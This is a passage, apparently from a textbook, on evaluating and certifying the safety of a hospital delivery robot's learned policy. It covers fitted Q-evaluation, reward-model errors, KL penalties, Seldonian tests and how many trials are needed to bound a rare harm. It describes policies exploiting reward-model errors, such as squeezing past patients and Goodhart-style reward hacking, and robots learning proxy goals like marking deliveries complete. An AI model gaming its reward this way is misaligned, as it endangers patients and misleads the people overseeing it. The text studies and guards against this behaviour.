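*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying ratios. It learns a value function by repeatedly fitting Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ · (the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the new policy would choose)

Data from different runs can be combined wherever the runs pass through the same state, so every recorded crossing of the lobby helps estimate the value of crossing it, whatever the robot did before or afterwards. The log therefore has to cover the states and actions that the new policy would reach, but it doesn't have to contain whole runs like the policy's own.

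The method assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a hidden confounder can bias its estimates. The network must also be able to represent every intermediate target, not only the final answer, or the fitting can diverge even with unlimited data.

Repeated fitting can make value estimates diverge even when the estimator can represent the correct values. Suppose the robot goes from the pharmacy to a ward and stays there, and every reward is 0, so both places are worth 0. The estimator has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of the pharmacy as w and the ward as 2w, so it is exactly right when w is 0. But with γ = 0.9 and equally many records from each place, every round of fitting multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it passes 2,000 within 100 rounds. A larger network does not reliably fix this, because it can represent more functions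 and must also be able to represent the targets computed from them.

A third approach is to train a model of the environment on the log and run the new policy inside it. Staff can then watch the simulated runs and count near-collisions. But the model has to be accurate in every state the policy reaches, and Kim and Sreenath's experiments showed how far a simulated run can drift from reality while several models still make similar predictions.

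| Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the old policy's probabilities, and runs like the new policy's | a handful of runs decide the estimate |
| Fitted values | complete states, a suitable network, and records of the states and actions the policy reaches | the values drift or diverge |
| Learned model | accurate predictions wherever the policy goes | small errors build up into runs that couldn't happen |

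If the three estimates disagree, the hospital should distrust all of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all three come from the same log and usually use the same rewards and costs. A better evaluation uses labels that were not used in training, such as the nurse's scan when the medicine arrives.

### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

With preference data, developers often check that the reward model predicts raters' choices, then judge the policy by its predicted reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why good predictions on recorded comparisons aren't enough. Training favours behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to favour behaviour whose reward is overestimated. It can also move the policy towards behaviour that was rare or absent in the data, where nobody has checked the predictions.

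Suppose the robot met a patient in a corridor in 1,000 logged decisions, and it waited in 999 of them and squeezed past in one. The true reward is 1 for waiting and −3 for squeezing past. The reward model predicts the reward for waiting correctly but predicts 2 for squeezing past. Its average error over the log is only 5/1,000 = 0.005, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward will squeeze past every time, because 2 is greater than 1.

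A low enough average error would rule this out, because the error on any one action can't exceed the average error divided by that action's share of the log. To reverse the ranking here, the model's errors on the two actions must add up to at least 4, so an average error below 0.004 guarantees that waiting comes first. If squeezing past made up only one record in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000004. If it never appeared in the log, even zero error on the log wouldn't rule out a reversal.

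*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces. A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how quickly the policy improves in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model ranking every pair of responses correctly can improve a policy more slowly than one that gets most pairs wrong, if the accurate model gives the policy's usual responses almost equal scores.

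One partial remedy is to keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model with importance weights, so that the comparisons most relevant to the current policy count most. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't supply judgements about responses that nobody recorded, and the method requires the probability that the original policy would write each response.

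### What regularisation repairs

A penalty for departing from a reference policy limits the damage from a wrong reward. If the reference policy squeezes past once in 1,000 decisions, as in the log, training multiplies the odds of squeezing past by e^(1/β), where 1 is the predicted advantage of squeezing past over waiting and β is the strength of the penalty. The robot then squeezes past on 0.3 per cent of decisions with β = 1, 13 per cent with β = 0.2, and 96 per cent with β = 0.1. The penalty works if it is strong compared with the error in the reward, but the hospital doesn't know how large that error is.

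Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the usual penalty is enough. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new policy's behaviour. The answer depends largely on the tails of the reward error, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself unbounded and light-tailed, then loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous predicted reward while staying very close to the reference policy, with no gain in true value.

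For example, suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 10,000 to one in a million of the reference model's responses. A policy that produces such a response once in 1,000 raises its average score by 10, although the other 99.9 per cent of its responses are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006, roughly that of a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time from a fair coin.

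Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. A deliberate search did find high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that a policy would incur a large penalty for a tiny gain by producing it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the favourable theorem requires a reward model's errors to be independent of the true value, and in real reward models they probably are not. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure.

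*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) studies a stricter penalty, based on the average of π/π_ref rather than the average of its logarithm. In the example, this average doubles from 1 to 2, so the penalty is much more sensitive to the rare response. Neither penalty helps if the reference policy already behaves badly.

### Safety tests that can return no policy

The hospital can also decide in advance what evidence of safety it requires and refuse any policy without it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this refusal into the training algorithm. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which must not exceed 0, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

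Pr(g(the policy it returns) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It does this in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is 0 or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its present system.

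Let g be the average number of near-collisions per run minus 2, with δ = 0.05. Suppose the second part of the data provides 25 independent estimates of the candidate's near-collisions per run, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Student's t-test gives an upper bound of

1.6 + 1.71 · 1.5 / √25 = 2.11

so the algorithm returns no policy, although the candidate may well be safe. With 100 estimates and the same mean and spread, the bound is 1.85 and the candidate passes.

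The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when harms are rare and severe. Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range. If each estimate lies between 0 and 10, 100 estimates give a bound of 2.82, and the hospital would need about 940 estimates to pass. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with strict guarantees "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and those that rely on approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

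One test of the method used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy chose the insulin dose before meals. The algorithm had to avoid making low blood sugar more common than it was under the existing policy. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that broke this rule, and it could improve on the existing policy with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

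Each diabetes record covered a single day, but a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a run, so the curse of horizon returns if the safety test uses importance weighting. The weighted estimates of harm would usually be far too low, so a t-test could approve a dangerous policy. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would account for the enormous range of the weights, but the algorithm would then almost always return no policy.

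The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the data and that the hospital doesn't keep trying new candidates until one passes. If it tests 20 unsafe policies at δ = 0.05, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64 per cent. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't cover harms the user never considered.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models. Its algorithm learns a cost model from comparisons of which response is more harmful, trains the language model under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit, then tests the model's average cost on held-out prompts. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. That result supports only a failure rate below about 10 per cent,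 which just meets the limit set by δ.

The larger weakness is that "unsafe" here means a high score from the same cost model that steered training, so the test can't detect harm that this model misses. The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues set it at a cost of 0, but they train the cost model only on comparisons, which, as Latham and Moharrami pointed out, don't determine where zero lies. The hospital could fix both problems by having people judge whether the held-out responses are acceptable and applying the statistical test to those judgements.

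### Testing priorities with a few questions

Another kind of test checks whether the robot has the right priorities, without estimating how well it will perform. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) looks for the smallest set of questions that would show this. It calls a policy aligned if, from every state, its return under the human's reward function is the best possible or within a set margin of it.

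The eight logged trajectories show why a short test can work. Suppose the robot values each delivery at a and each near-collision at −b, and the hospital wants it to choose trajectory C. Comparing C with each of the others would take seven questions, but two are enough. If the robot prefers C to A, then b is more than half of a. If it prefers C to E, then b is less than twice a. Together, these two bounds imply that it also prefers C to the other five.

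Brown and colleagues apply the same idea to whole environments. They list the inequalities that the robot's reward function must satisfy for the human's best actions to also be the robot's, then drop any that follow from the rest. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, this left two inequalities to check. They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check a robot for an infinite family of environments, if the tester can see the robot's entire optimal policy in both.

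These proofs assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action under some reward function. This is a strong assumption for a trained network, and the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. The tests with a few questions also assume that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. A robot whose reward also penalises waiting would pass the two questions about C if none of the three runs involved waiting, but it might then squeeze past a patient who blocked the corridor.

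A tester who can observe only a policy's actions cannot verify it exactly, because the policy may act differently the next time it reaches the same state. This limit applies to cloned policies, which have no reward function to query.

In a driving simulator with scripted preferences, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

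Later work has questioned the shared features in particular. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that ignoring differences between a person's concepts and a machine's can cause systematic errors about what the person values. If the robot's idea of "a person" leaves out someone lying on the floor, its answers about near-collisions will sound right but omit near-collisions with that person. Brown and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that robots can learn to notice when their features don't explain a person's choices and ask for new ones. The 2024 thesis *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* reviews the method but doesn't count verification among its contributions. It notes that checking every state is often impossible in tasks such as driving.

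### Fresh raters and revealing situations

The reward model probably fails to penalise problems that the people who labelled its training data overlook, so the hospital should ask new raters, including patients, to judge recordings of the new policy in a simulator or a closed corridor. The raters shouldn't know which policy produced each recording, and they should judge safety separately from performance. It also helps to include recordings of porters and of the policy trained on zero rewards. If the raters can't tell the trained policy from the zero-reward one, the labels probably contributed little.

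Ordinary runs often can't show whether the robot learned the intended goal or something that merely correlated with it in the log. To find out, the hospital has to set up situations in which the two would lead to different actions.

| Intended goal | What the robot may have learned | Revealing situation |
|---|---|---|
| Bring medicine to a nurse | Mark the delivery as complete | The ward door is locked |
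| Wait for slow patients | Finish on time | A volunteer with a walking frame blocks the corridor during a late run |
| Keep clear of people | Keep clear of whatever the sensor detects | A child-sized dummy stands below the sensor's usual range |
| Pass on the safer side | Keep to the left | The obstacle is on the left |

For the chatbot, the paired questions in which the patient suggests a right and then a wrong diagnosis serve the same purpose. Someone who didn't choose the training data should write some of these tests, because a curator who overlooked children when collecting the data may overlook them again. The tests also have to stay out of later training, or the robot may learn to handle only the dummy.

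### How many trials a rare harm needs

A policy that passes these checks can start supervised trials, first at low speed in a closed corridor with volunteers, then on one ward with a porter holding a stop button. If the porter stops the robot to prevent a collision, the hospital should count that run as a violation, because good supervision would otherwise make the policy look safe.

Even a long series of trials without a violation supports only a modest claim about the violation rate. If each trial independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So 300 trials without a violation show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At 200 deliveries a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean an average of two violations daily.

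After n clean trials, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a rate below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a rate below one in 10,000. One violation in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the hospital then retrains the robot to fix the fault, it should restart the count because the policy has changed.

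The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. Three hundred runs down the same empty corridor on one afternoon are closer to one trial repeated than to 300 independent trials. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. If patients with walking frames appear in 5 per cent of the runs, the 300 trials include only about 15 encounters with them. Even if all 15 are clean, they support only the claim that the rate for these patients is below 18 per cent. To support the same limit for them as for patients overall, the hospital needs 300 trials with walking frames.
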